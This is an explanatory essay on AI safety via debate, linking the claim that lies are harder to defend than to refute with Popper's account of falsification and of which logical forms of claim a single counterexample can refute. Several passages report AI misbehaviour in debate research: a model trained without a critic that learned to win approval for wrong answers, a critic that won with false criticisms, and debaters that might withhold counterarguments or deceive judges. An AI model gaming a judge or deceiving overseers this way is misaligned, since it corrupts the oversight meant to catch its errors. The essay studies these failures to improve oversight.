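# Counterexamples, quantifiers and the burden of proof in AI debate

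## How a debate between AI systems works, and what its central claim assumes

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to argue this way in prose.

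Debate is meant to address a problem with human feedback. Developers often train an AI system by asking people to rate its behaviour and rewarding the behaviour that gets high ratings. This works as long as people can recognise good behaviour, even if they could not produce it themselves. A person who could never control a robot's joints can still tell whether the robot did a backflip. But an answer to a hard question may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Irving and colleagues proposed training systems to point out flaws as well as to give answers. A reported flaw may not be real, so the side defending the answer needs a chance to reply. That reply may have its own flaw, which the other side can point out in turn, and the exchange becomes a debate.

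AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question among themselves and take a majority vote, with no judge to convince. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the 2018 game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see the question.
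2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge also needs an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues give the example "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

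"AI safety via debate" illustrates the process with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped reading there would side with Bob. Alice then says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the judge's mind.

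The debate follows a single line of argument, so most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali never comes up. A debater who abandons its line loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii in her second turn, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debater also needs to find a flaw in only one of its opponent's points. Judges of competitive debates between people, by contrast, penalise a speaker who leaves any of the other side's arguments unanswered.

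Both debaters in this game choose what to argue for. In experiments, however, researchers often assign the sides in advance, with an honest debater defending the correct answer and a dishonest debater defending an incorrect one. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that had learned to play perfectly would be honest.

### Training by debate

The main purpose of debate is to train the model. A developer has copies of the same model play both sides, as developers of Go programs do, and uses the judge's decisions as the reward. After training, the system can skip the debate and stop once it has given its answer in step 2. To save human time, the developer can also train a second model to predict human verdicts and have it judge most of the debates.

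The debaters are trained only to win. Irving and Askell (2019) state in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that truth affects the debaters only through the judge's decisions. Training pushes the model towards whatever judges reward, which is honesty if they reliably reward true statements.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. They used a proposer-critic debate, in which one system offers an answer and the other assesses it without proposing another. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. When the researchers trained the model without a critic, it learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.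 Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

### Why a judge might decide a question he cannot answer

Go is the simplest illustration. If a program far stronger than any person shows a novice its best move, the novice cannot assess it. But a second copy of the program can show a countermove, the first can reply, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. The strength of the first move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. One game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree, because each was looking for the continuation most damaging to the other. OpenAI's *AI safety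 via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the proposal, compares the judge to a jury that listens to opposing expert witnesses.

In a more demanding example, Alice and Bob debate a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the disagreement to one inference, simple enough for the judge to check even if he does not know what some of the words mean. Alice cannot switch to another lemma, because she said this was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this example, and asked whether a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but is not.

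In both examples the judge ends up with something he can check for himself, and debate requires this. If two debaters have seen the result of a coin flip and the judge never will, they can argue forever without helping him decide. In a game that OpenAI built for human players, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not, but each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to say it is something else, perhaps a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above and below. Each new lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and eventually the two disagree about one pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest player usually won in informal play. Irving and Askell were cautious about this result because a judge can catch a human liar by demanding many details quickly, and an AI system might invent details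 as fluently as it reports them.

### The central claim

Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The supposed difficulty is in winning with a lie, since telling one is easy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) words the assumption slightly better by saying that it is harder to lie *convincingly*.

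If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that several other things follow. The most important is that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own. They do not present the central claim as a theorem, and they say that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

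The evidence in "AI safety via debate" came from a toy experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two debaters who could see the whole image each declared a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. When the liar did not have to declare a digit beforehand, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. The liar could then adapt its answer to the pixels already revealed, so a lie is evidently harder to refute when the liar can keep it vague.

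The claim is empirical, and later results vary with the setting. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer with no opponent, brought no such improvement. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and in some settings debate made them less accurate. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate failed when critiques had no length limit. The critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost all problems, which must have included many that the other side had solved correctly. In that setting, making a false criticism was easier than defending a correct solution against it. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly.

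The claim also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides meets this condition, but both debaters can still be too weak to find a flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists among its key assumptions the absence of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate. It also assumes that the models do not hold back good counterarguments during training, and that human judgments are reliable enough on the questions that reach a person. Irving and Askell suspect, based only on intuition, that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnifies the errors of those below it.

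Even if the central claim were true, it would guarantee only correct verdicts. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win in several honest ways, and can choose among them to influence what else the judge comes to believe.

### "For every" and "there is"

To refute a lie, a debater must show the judge evidence against it, and what evidence exists depends partly on the lie's logical form. The two forms that matter most are the universal claim, "for every x, P(x)", written ∀x P(x), and the existential claim, "there is an x such that P(x)", written ∃x P(x). Logicians call "for every" and "there is" quantifiers.

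People deny such claims correctly all the time without knowing the notation. Kleinberg (2005), in *Quantifiers*, a set of course notes from Cornell University, takes the sentence "Everyone at Cornell is at least 18 years old." The natural way to disagree is to say that one knows somebody at Cornell who is younger. The denial of "every" is "some are not":

- "Not every x is P" means "there is an x that is not P."
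- "There is no x that is P" means "every x is not P."

The first line is easy to get wrong during an argument. MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), in a textbook chapter on logical formulas, uses the example "Not everyone likes ice cream", which means that at least one person does not like it, not that everyone dislikes it. A debater who wants to refute "everyone likes ice cream" therefore needs to prove only that one person does not like it.

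A witness is an object that lets the judge check that a claim is true, or that it is false. If someone claims that at least one NBA player makes over ten million dollars a year, one player's contract can show that the claim is true, so the contract is a witness of truth. A 17-year-old student with a Cornell identity card is a witness of falsity for the claim that everyone at Cornell is at least 18. A witness of falsity against a universal claim is usually called a counterexample. It has to come from the set the claim is about, so a 17-year-old at another university would not disprove the claim about Cornell.

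But no single contract can refute the basketball claim. One player earning two million dollars doesn't rule out another earning twelve, so a sceptic would have to check every salary in the league.

The same contrast appears in two claims about a computer program. "This program gives the right output on every input" is a universal claim, and "there is an input on which this program fails" is an existential claim. If "fails" means "does not give the right output", each claim is the exact denial of the other, so exactly one of them is true.

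Suppose the program is meant to sort lists of numbers but loses duplicates. An honest debater can show the judge the input 3, 1, 1 and the output 1, 3. That one case refutes the first sentence and proves the second, and the judge doesn't need to understand the code. Now suppose the program is correct and a dishonest debater insists that it fails somewhere. Even if the honest debater runs it on a thousand lists and gets the right answer every time, the dishonest one can still say that the failure is elsewhere. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), where he said that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but "is hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence." He wanted programmers to supply proofs of correctness instead. Karl Popper had earlier built a philosophy of science on a similar asymmetry.

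The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* attributes an exception to Dijkstra himself: if a program has only finitely many possible inputs, one can test them all. This helps only when the number is small. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take more than 500 years, far longer than a judge in a debate has.

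Ordinary answers often contain such claims without the words "for every" or "there is". When Alice answers the vacation question with "Alaska", she implies that no destination is better, which is a universal claim. Bob offers "Bali" as a counterexample, and Alice tries to show that it isn't one with her remark about the passport. Longer exchanges of this kind correspond to mixed claims, which nest "for every" and "there is" inside each other.

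The rules of a debate can also prevent a debater from showing a counterexample. In the MNIST experiment, successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. An image of an 8 must have white strokes in certain places, and one black pixel in such a place would refute the claim that the image is an 8. But the debaters could reveal only pixels that were not black. Irving and colleagues thought that this restriction probably explained the pattern, because the honest debater could see the evidence against the lie but could not show it to the judge. The judge then has to fall back on some default verdict. How far the central claim holds therefore depends on which logical forms of claim, when false, leave an opponent something to show.

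## Popper on why laws can be refuted but not proved

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) worked out which claims an observation can refute. He published the argument in Vienna in 1934, more than eighty years before anyone proposed debate between AI systems, and it appeared in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959).

Popper was arguing with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted a test to separate science from metaphysics. One of its leaders, Moritz Schlick, held that a genuine statement must be open to conclusive verification. Popper objected that this would rule out the laws of physics, which nobody can conclusively verify. He proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it, and he called such theories falsifiable. He didn't think other theories were meaningless, or even useless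 to scientists, since atomism, for instance, was untestable for most of its history.

### The argument step by step

Take the claim "All ravens are black."

1. The claim covers every raven at every place and time, so there is no limit to the number of cases.
2. Observation yields singular statements, such as "this raven is black", and people only ever collect finitely many of them.
3. No finite set of singular statements entails the claim. However many black ravens a naturalist has recorded, the next one could be white without any contradiction. Observation therefore cannot prove the claim.
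4. The claim does entail something about each particular bird: if it is a raven, it is black.
5. The singular statement "this raven is white" contradicts that. Observation can therefore refute the claim.

The refutation uses the logical rule *modus tollens*. If a theory t entails a prediction p, and p is false, then t is false. Popper writes this as ((t → p) · p̄) → t̄, where the dot means "and" and the bar means "not".

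Popper's example of a prediction starts from the law that a thread breaks whenever its load exceeds its tensile strength. A particular thread has a tensile strength of one pound, and somebody hangs a two-pound weight on it. The law and these two facts together entail that the thread will break. If it doesn't break, at least one of the three premises is false, but if it does, nothing follows about any other thread.

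Popper points out that strict deduction from singular statements can show that a universal statement is false, but never that it is true. He accepted David Hume's argument that past cases, however numerous, never logically guarantee a general rule, but refuting a rule doesn't require such a guarantee.

Confirming instances are weaker evidence than they seem. By itself, "All swans are white" entails only conditional statements such as "if there is a swan at this spot, it is white", which is true of any spot without a swan. Most of the universe contains no swans, so "All swans are white" and "All swans are black" both have countless such instances. A debater who lists cases that fit a universal claim may therefore have shown the judge very little.

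### Unlimited and limited "all"

Step 3 of the argument fails if there are only a few ravens and somebody can inspect every one. Popper therefore distinguishes two kinds of universal statement:

- **Strictly universal:** "The energy of a harmonic oscillator never falls below a certain amount." This is meant to hold at any place and time, for an unlimited number of oscillators.
- **Numerically universal:** "No human being now living on the earth is taller than eight feet." This covers a finite group of people, and with enough time one could measure them all.

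Formal logic writes both statements with the same "for every", but the claim about height is shorthand for a finite list of singular statements, one for each living person, all of which can be checked. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) finds a precedent for this distinction in Kant, who separated strict universality from a merely "comparative" or assumed kind.

Popper says that no argument can settle whether the laws of nature are strictly universal, because the world might turn out to contain only finitely many oscillators. He proposes to treat laws as strictly universal because he finds it more fruitful, so the impossibility of proving a law by observation depends partly on a decision about how to read it.

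Many claims in a debate are only numerically universal. "This program gives the right output on every 64-bit number" is one, because it covers a finite list of numbers, although the list is too long for anyone to check. For a claim about ten inputs, the asymmetry disappears in practice, because the debater defending it can show the output for all ten.

### Claims that something exists

Popper calls a claim such as "There are white ravens" strictly existential, because it names no particular place, time or individual. He also rewrites laws as denials of existence. The law of conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", which a single working machine would refute.

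One white raven is enough to verify "There are white ravens", just as one contract was enough to verify the claim about basketball salaries. A sceptic could try to refute the salary claim by checking the whole league, but no observation can refute the claim about ravens, because nobody can search the whole universe, past and future included.

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper considers the claim that some finite series of Latin couplets will make the Devil appear if a person recites it in the right manner at the right time and place. The forum thread *Karl Popper* (Pelle, 2019) reproduces the passage. A single success would verify the claim, but a failure would not refute it, because the reciter may have used the wrong verses, or the right ones on the wrong day.

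Some of Popper's positivist friends told him that the claim was empirical and simply false. He agreed that it was false, but asked what observation could have shown this. He added that on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, evidence cannot even lower the claim's probability, because in an infinite universe almost any existential claim starts out practically certain and stays there. Popper concluded that people who reject the claim must have reasons other than observation. A judge would presumably reject the Devil claim for such reasons too, not because the opposing debater had refuted it.

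The claim can't be refuted because it has no boundaries. An existential claim is refutable when it specifies where and when to look. Banno (2020), in *Confirmable and influential metaphysics*, a forum summary of a paper by the philosopher John Watkins, gives the example of a claim that a car is in a garage today, which anyone can check by looking. But someone who believes there is a flying saucer at a US military base can keep believing it after a search of every known base by saying that the saucer is at a secret one.

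Popper similarly contrasts "There are white ravens", which is irrefutable, with "There is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo", which a visitor can check. The denial of the second statement, that no bird in the zoo is a white raven, is numerically universal, so a complete search can prove it, provided the searcher can recognise a white raven.

A theory can also supply boundaries. The claim "There is an element with atomic number 72" doesn't specify where to look, and attempts to find the element failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Chemists then found it and named it hafnium. Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, a postscript to the earlier book, concludes that an existential claim that is untestable in isolation can be testable as part of a theory.

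### What can serve as a refutation

A white raven refutes the law that all ravens are black only once people accept that the raven is there. Popper calls a statement that can refute a law a "basic statement". It has the form "There is a so-and-so in region k", where k is a particular place and time. The event it reports must also be observable, so that other people in the right position could check the report.

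Basic statements are not certain. In principle, investigators can always test them further, but in practice they stop when they reach statements that are easy to test and that they agree on. Popper compares this to a jury's verdict. The jurors follow a procedure and agree on a statement about what happened, but their agreement doesn't make it true, and a court may later overturn it.

For this reason, Popper wanted scientists to drop a theory only when a reproducible effect contradicted it, not because of one odd report. In the 1920s the physicist Dayton Miller repeated Albert Michelson's experiment on the speed of light and got a positive result, where Michelson had found nothing. Later tests again found nothing, and physicists attributed Miller's result to an unknown error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one genuine counter-instance logically refutes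 a law, but in practice one conflicting observation is never enough.

In a debate, the judge has to decide whether to accept the basic statement. If a debater says a program fails on a particular input and the judge can run the program, he can check for himself. If he has to take the debater's word for the output, a failure would still refute the claim that the program always works, but he can't confirm that the program failed.

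### Is the difference only verbal?

Refuting "All swans are white" amounts to verifying "There is a swan that is not white." Some critics concluded from this that falsification and verification are the same thing, and that there is no asymmetry between them.

Popper accepts the critics' premises and calls them trivially true. He had already written in his 1934 book that universal and existential statements are logically symmetrical. The asymmetry appears once one limits evidence to finite sets of singular statements. If the statements in such a set are true, they may refute a universal law, but they can never establish one. Calling the refutation of a law a verification of its negation doesn't change this.

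Popper also argues that universal claims are stronger than existential ones. "Everything has property P" entails "this thing has P", which entails "something has P", and neither inference works in reverse. Scientists want strong claims because they explain particular events, which existential claims usually cannot do.

This reply convincingly defends the asymmetry, but the objection matters more in a debate than in Popper's theory of science. The honest debater may be defending either the universal claim or its denial, as with the sorting program. The asymmetry helps whichever debater can show an instance, so it helps the honest debater only when the universal claim is false.

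Another objection is that refutations are never certain, because the observation behind them may be mistaken. If an astronomer reports that a planet is further from the sun than it was last month, this refutes the theory that all planets move in circles centred on the sun, unless the measurement was wrong. Popper grants this, but says it is a different kind of problem from the one that prevents laws from being proved. Even if every observation were infallible, no finite number of them would establish a law.

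### Which assumption is to blame?

The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, raised a more serious difficulty. Scientists almost never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. When the thread fails to break, the law may be false, but the thread may also be stronger than the label says, or the weight lighter. Written out, with L for the law and C for everything else that went into the prediction:

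- If L and C are both true, the thread breaks.
- The thread did not break.
- Therefore L is false, or C is false, or both are.

Logic alone doesn't show what is at fault when a prediction fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of a wrong prediction about Mercury's orbit, which scientists might blame on general relativity, human error, or one of the theories behind their instruments.

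Popper agrees that a failed prediction refutes only the whole bundle. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, he explains how scientists narrow down which part is wrong. They treat most of the bundle as background knowledge and vary it between tests, so that a mistake in it is less likely to produce the same failure each time. They also look for crucial tests, in which two rival hypotheses share the same background but predict different results. Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight during the 1919 solar eclipse was one such test, because Newton's and Einstein's theories predicted different shifts.

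These methods reduce the risk but do not remove it. Popper says that blaming one hypothesis is itself a conjecture that may be wrong, and that there is no routine procedure for making it.

Counterexamples in a debate have the same weakness. When Alice brought up the passport, she was attacking an assumption behind Bob's counterexample, that the traveller could get to Bali. A debate has some advantage here, because the debaters can argue about the disputed assumption in their next exchange. But each exchange uses up part of a limited debate, and a losing debater has good reason to dispute one assumption after another.

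### Rescuing a theory after it fails

Since the blame can always go elsewhere, a determined defender can save any theory. Popper lists four ways of doing this:

- add a new assumption made up for the purpose, which he calls an *ad hoc* hypothesis;
- change a definition;
- doubt the competence or honesty of the experimenter;
- doubt the ability of the theorist, for instance by insisting that somebody will one day derive the awkward result from the old theory after all.

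Of the ways to protect a law from refutation, changing a definition is perhaps the easiest to overlook. The philosopher Hans Cornelius treated "lead melts at about 335°C" as part of the definition of lead. A metal that resembled lead in every other respect but melted at a different temperature would then not be lead, so the statement could never be false. Popper treats it as a claim about the world, that an element with atomic number 82 always melts at this temperature, whatever people call it.

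He concedes that none of these moves is illogical. The form of a theory doesn't show whether it is refutable, because that also depends on how its defenders behave. The remedy is therefore a set of rules that scientists decide to follow:

- Accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory more open to refutation than before.
- Treat a theory with a changed definition as a new theory, and test it again from the beginning.
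- Answer a repeatable experiment only with another experiment.
- Disregard promises of derivations that nobody has yet produced.

The rule about new assumptions allows some rescues of a theory. When astronomers in the early 19th century saw that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Popper's account of Marxism. Marxists had expected capitalism to collapse first in the most advanced economies. When this did not happen, they blamed counter-revolutionaries without saying which actions they meant or what people should now expect.

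Good and bad rescues are not always easy to tell apart. In 1934 Popper gave the physicists FitzGerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving objects contract as an example of a bad rescue. It reconciled the existing theory with Michelson's experiment, but Popper thought that no observation could test it. He later added a note admitting his mistake, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out. The hypothesis was testable, though less so than Einstein's theory.

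Popper's rules suit people who want to discover their own mistakes. Debaters trained only to win have no such motive, so in practice the judge would have to enforce the rules and notice when a debater has turned "all lead melts at 335°C" into a definition.

### Statistical claims

Suppose somebody claims that a coin is fair, and it lands heads a hundred times in a row. A fair coin does this with a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Since that isn't zero, the result doesn't contradict the claim, and neither would any other finite series of tosses.

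Physics is full of statistical hypotheses, and Popper admitted that their irrefutability looked like "a fatal blow" to his whole approach. Yet physicists routinely reject such hypotheses by treating extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. Popper asked what entitles them to do this, and how improbable a result has to be to count as ruled out.

Popper answered the first question by showing what happens if people never do this. One can "explain" gravity by supposing that particles move at random and that the universe lasts long enough. There will then almost certainly be a period in which everything happens to move as the law of gravity requires, and we may be living in it. This explanation fits any regularity, so it is worthless. Popper therefore proposed a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents.

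The rule does not answer the second question. In a later note, Popper says that the fit between a hypothesis and a series of results is a matter of degree, and that working out what to accept is a main problem of mathematical statistics. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up the requirement that an observation strictly contradict the claim it refutes. An observation refutes a statistical claim only relative to a chosen threshold.

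Claims about AI systems are often statistical. If a developer says that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, one failure is not a counterexample. Even thirty failures in a hundred randomly chosen requests would not strictly contradict the claim, but a judge who ignored them for that reason could never reject a statistical claim. The debaters can also argue about whether the requests were chosen at random.

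### "Every" followed by "some"

"Every metal has a solvent" means that for every metal there is some substance that dissolves it. This mixes a universal claim with an existential one, and seems to have the disadvantages of both. Dissolving fifty metals doesn't prove it, because there may be other metals, and finding a metal that resists a thousand substances doesn't refute it, because the next substance may work.

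The philosopher of science Carl Hempel used mixed claims to argue against Popper's criterion in "Studies in the Logic of Confirmation" (1945). Scientists make many such claims, so a criterion that excludes them all would exclude too much. Watkins later called them "all-and-some" statements. Banno reports Watkins's view that they can be neither verified nor falsified. One example is "Every event has a cause."

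Popper had encouraged this reading in his 1934 book with a sentence he later called "somewhat unguarded". He never meant that all mixed claims are irrefutable. Whether one can be refuted depends on whether its "some" has a limit. "Whenever this coin lands heads, the next toss lands tails" is mixed, and two heads in a row refute it. "Whenever this coin lands heads, some later toss lands tails" is irrefutable, because there is no limit on how late the tails may come.

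Popper shows the same thing with two conjectures about prime numbers, both unproved when he wrote:

- Goldbach's conjecture: for every x there is a y such that x + y and (2 + x) − y are both prime.
- The twin-prime conjecture: for every x there is a y such that x + y and (2 + x) + y are both prime.

Here x and y are whole numbers from 1 upwards. The first conjecture is equivalent to the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, since its two primes add up to 2 + 2x. The second is equivalent to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The two formulas differ only in that one has a plus sign where the other has a minus sign.

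The minus sign makes Goldbach's conjecture refutable. When x = 4, the even number is 10 and only y = 1, 2 and 3 need checking; y = 1 already gives 5 + 5. For any x greater than 1, at most x − 1 checks are enough, so if some even number were not the sum of two primes, a finite calculation would show it. With the plus sign, y has no upper limit. A mathematician who searches far beyond some x without finding a pair has not refuted the statement, because a pair may lie further on.

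Popper adds that this could change. Suppose someone proved that if any twin primes lie beyond a given number, the first pair comes before roughly double that number. A search that found no pair in that range would then refute the twin-prime conjecture. So whether a claim is refutable can depend on what people know as well as on its wording.

Hempel's criticism therefore holds only for mixed claims with an unlimited "some". A debater could make "every metal has a solvent" refutable by changing it to "every metal dissolves in one of these five acids", since a single metal that dissolved in none of them would refute it. But this claim is stronger, and it may be false even if the original is true. Mixed claims also resemble games in which one side picks a metal and the other has to answer with a solvent.

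### Possible in principle

A scientist can leave a question open, but the judge in a debate has to name a winner. Popper says that when someone reports a sea serpent and gives no way to check the report, scientists suspend judgment rather than call it a lie.

Popper's critics had remarked that it would be difficult to verify that a perpetual motion machine exists, since one might have to search the whole world for it. Popper replied, "I have never worried about this 'difficulty'", and said that he had drawn no conclusion from it. He called isolated existential claims untestable because it is logically impossible to refute them by observation, however much effort is made. Similarly, a claim counts as falsifiable if a contradicting observation is possible, even if nobody could ever make it.

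By this standard, Goldbach's conjecture would be falsifiable even if its smallest exception had more digits than any computer could store. The claim that a program is correct would also be falsifiable, even if the program failed on only one 64-bit number. An honest debater who had that number could refute the claim in a single statement, but Popper's argument doesn't cover how long it would take to find the number.

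## Claims that one counterexample refutes cheaply

In a debate it isn't enough that a counterexample exists. The honest debater also has to be able to use it, and the cost of doing so has three parts:

- **Finding it:** the debater has to know or work out an instance that breaks the claim.
- **Stating it:** the instance has to fit within the debate's length limit.
- **Checking it:** the judge has to confirm that the claim covers this instance, and that the instance really breaks it.

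The list 3, 1, 1 is an easy counterexample for the sorting program that loses duplicates. Most programmers would think of trying a repeated number, the list is short, and the judge only has to run the program and look at the output.

Other counterexamples are easy to check but very hard to find. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test on its derivatives, another polynomial map reverses it. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, lists it among ten conjectures that AI disproved in 2026. The counterexample, an explicit map in three dimensions, took more than eighty years to find. Checking it takes only routine algebra to confirm that the map passes the derivative test and sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse.

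A counterexample is sometimes too long to write out. For instance, a program may fail only by running too slowly on an input of 100,000 numbers. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CodeHacker* when they used language models to break programs from coding competitions. They had the model write a short program that generates the input. A debater could do the same if the judge can run programs. In a debate in prose, a tight length limit can exclude a good objection, as the word limits in Kenton and colleagues' experiment sometimes did.

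Checking a counterexample also involves more than seeing the program fail. Shi and colleagues count an input as a counterexample only if it obeys the rules of the problem, a program known to be correct handles it, and the target program fails on it. If the task is to sort numbers, a crash on a list that contains a word doesn't count, because the list breaks the rules. The correct program is needed because nobody can tell that the target program's output is wrong without knowing the right one.

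A debater can search for hours before making a statement without using any of the judge's time. The length of the debate and the judge's ability are much harder to increase. Stronger AI debaters should therefore find more counterexamples, but these will be no easier for the judge to check.

### Universal claims over checkable cases

*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "all continuous functions are differentiable". The function |x| refutes it. Its graph is an unbroken line with a corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1, so it has no derivative there. The judge has to check only this one function, even though the claim covers infinitely many.

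He also doesn't have to know how the debater found the counterexample, which could have been by guessing, by computer search, or by bad reasoning and luck. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives this as an advantage of having AI construct counterexamples, because the verifier can check whether the construction meets the conditions and ignore the reasoning that led to it. A proof of a universal claim, however, establishes the claim only if its reasoning is valid.

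In 2009 the mathematicians Borcea and Brändén asked whether, for every polynomial of a certain kind, the coefficients in a particular expansion stay below certain limits. In January 2026 GPT-5 Pro found a polynomial in five variables for which one coefficient in the expansion is 7,125, above the limit of 5 × 1,281 = 6,405. Comparing the two numbers is easy, but the judge must also accept that the polynomial is of the right kind and that the expansion is correct, which takes more work. Sra supplies code that recomputes the expansion.

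An instance from outside a claim's range can look like a counterexample. Sra mentions that an AI disproof of another conjecture, Connes rigidity, reportedly failed because the system used a group that the conjecture excludes. He accepts a counterexample into his collection only if it preserves the original hypotheses and quantifiers, so refuting a strengthened version of a conjecture doesn't count. Judges need the same rule, because without it a dishonest debater could "refute" a true claim by quietly making it stronger.

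### Claims that something is the best

Against Alice's answer to the vacation question, "Alaska", any better destination is a counterexample, and Bob can state one in a single word.

Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, perfect debaters need only two statements. Whenever Alice names a place that isn't the best, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by starting with the best. The judge compares only two destinations, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones for an AI system to answer. In amplification, the number of layers of questions has to grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations, like the rounds of a knockout tournament.

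Refuting a claim with one counterexample depends heavily on the judge's ability to rank the answers. Naming Bali was easy, but Alice and Bob then had to argue about the passport before the judge could tell whether Bali was better. If the judge can't rank two places, naming one of them refutes nothing. If his preferences run in a circle, so that he prefers Bali to Alaska, Crete to Bali and Alaska to Crete, every answer has a counterexample and the debater who answers second can always win.

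### Chains of argument

Anyone who offers a thousand-step proof claims that every step is sound, and one bad step refutes that claim. That step can be hard to find. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that the rest of a proof can be locally valid after a single wrong assertion, and that the error can be completely invisible on the surface.

Researchers have tested AI systems on finding bad steps in proofs. In *FaithSieve* (2026), the system receives a proof divided into numbered steps and must answer "correct" or give the number of the first erroneous step. Under the grading instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a model must read from the beginning, stop at the first bad step and report it. A solution gets full marks only if every step is correct and justified.

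*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test built from expert referees' reports on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, 13 of them flawed. A verifier gets credit only if it locates an error and correctly explains it. This is a sensible standard for debaters too, because a judge who hears the wrong reason will check the wrong thing.

The debaters can also narrow down a long argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater state what the first half of the argument establishes, and that the debaters then choose which half to discuss in detail. By repeating this, they can reduce a thousand-step argument to a single step in about ten rounds.

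A bad step refutes the argument, but the conclusion may still be true, since people often give faulty proofs of true theorems. Irving and colleagues accept this and would let the judge punish misleading behaviour that the other debater has exposed, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered.

### Existential claims with few cases or a named instance

The honest debater can refute "this program fails on one of these ten inputs" by running all ten, whereas "this program fails on some input" is hard to refute. Popper's claim about white ravens in the New York zoo is refutable for the same reason. This kind of refutation takes ten observations rather than one counterexample, and the work grows with the number of cases, so a judge who can look at ten outputs probably can't look at ten thousand.

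When a debater gives an example to support an existential claim, the example is also easy to refute. Suppose the debater says, "This program fails, for example on the list 5, 2, 2." The judge can run the program on that list, and if the output is right, the part of the claim about that list is false.

The broader claim that the program fails somewhere would remain unrefuted. A dishonest debater could name one list after another until the debate ended. Naming an instance is therefore useful only if the rules forbid the debater from switching to another.

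### Why one flaw is enough

Irving and colleagues extend the logic of counterexamples to everything a debater says. Under their rule, one flawed point loses the debate, so a debater is in effect claiming that all its points are sound.

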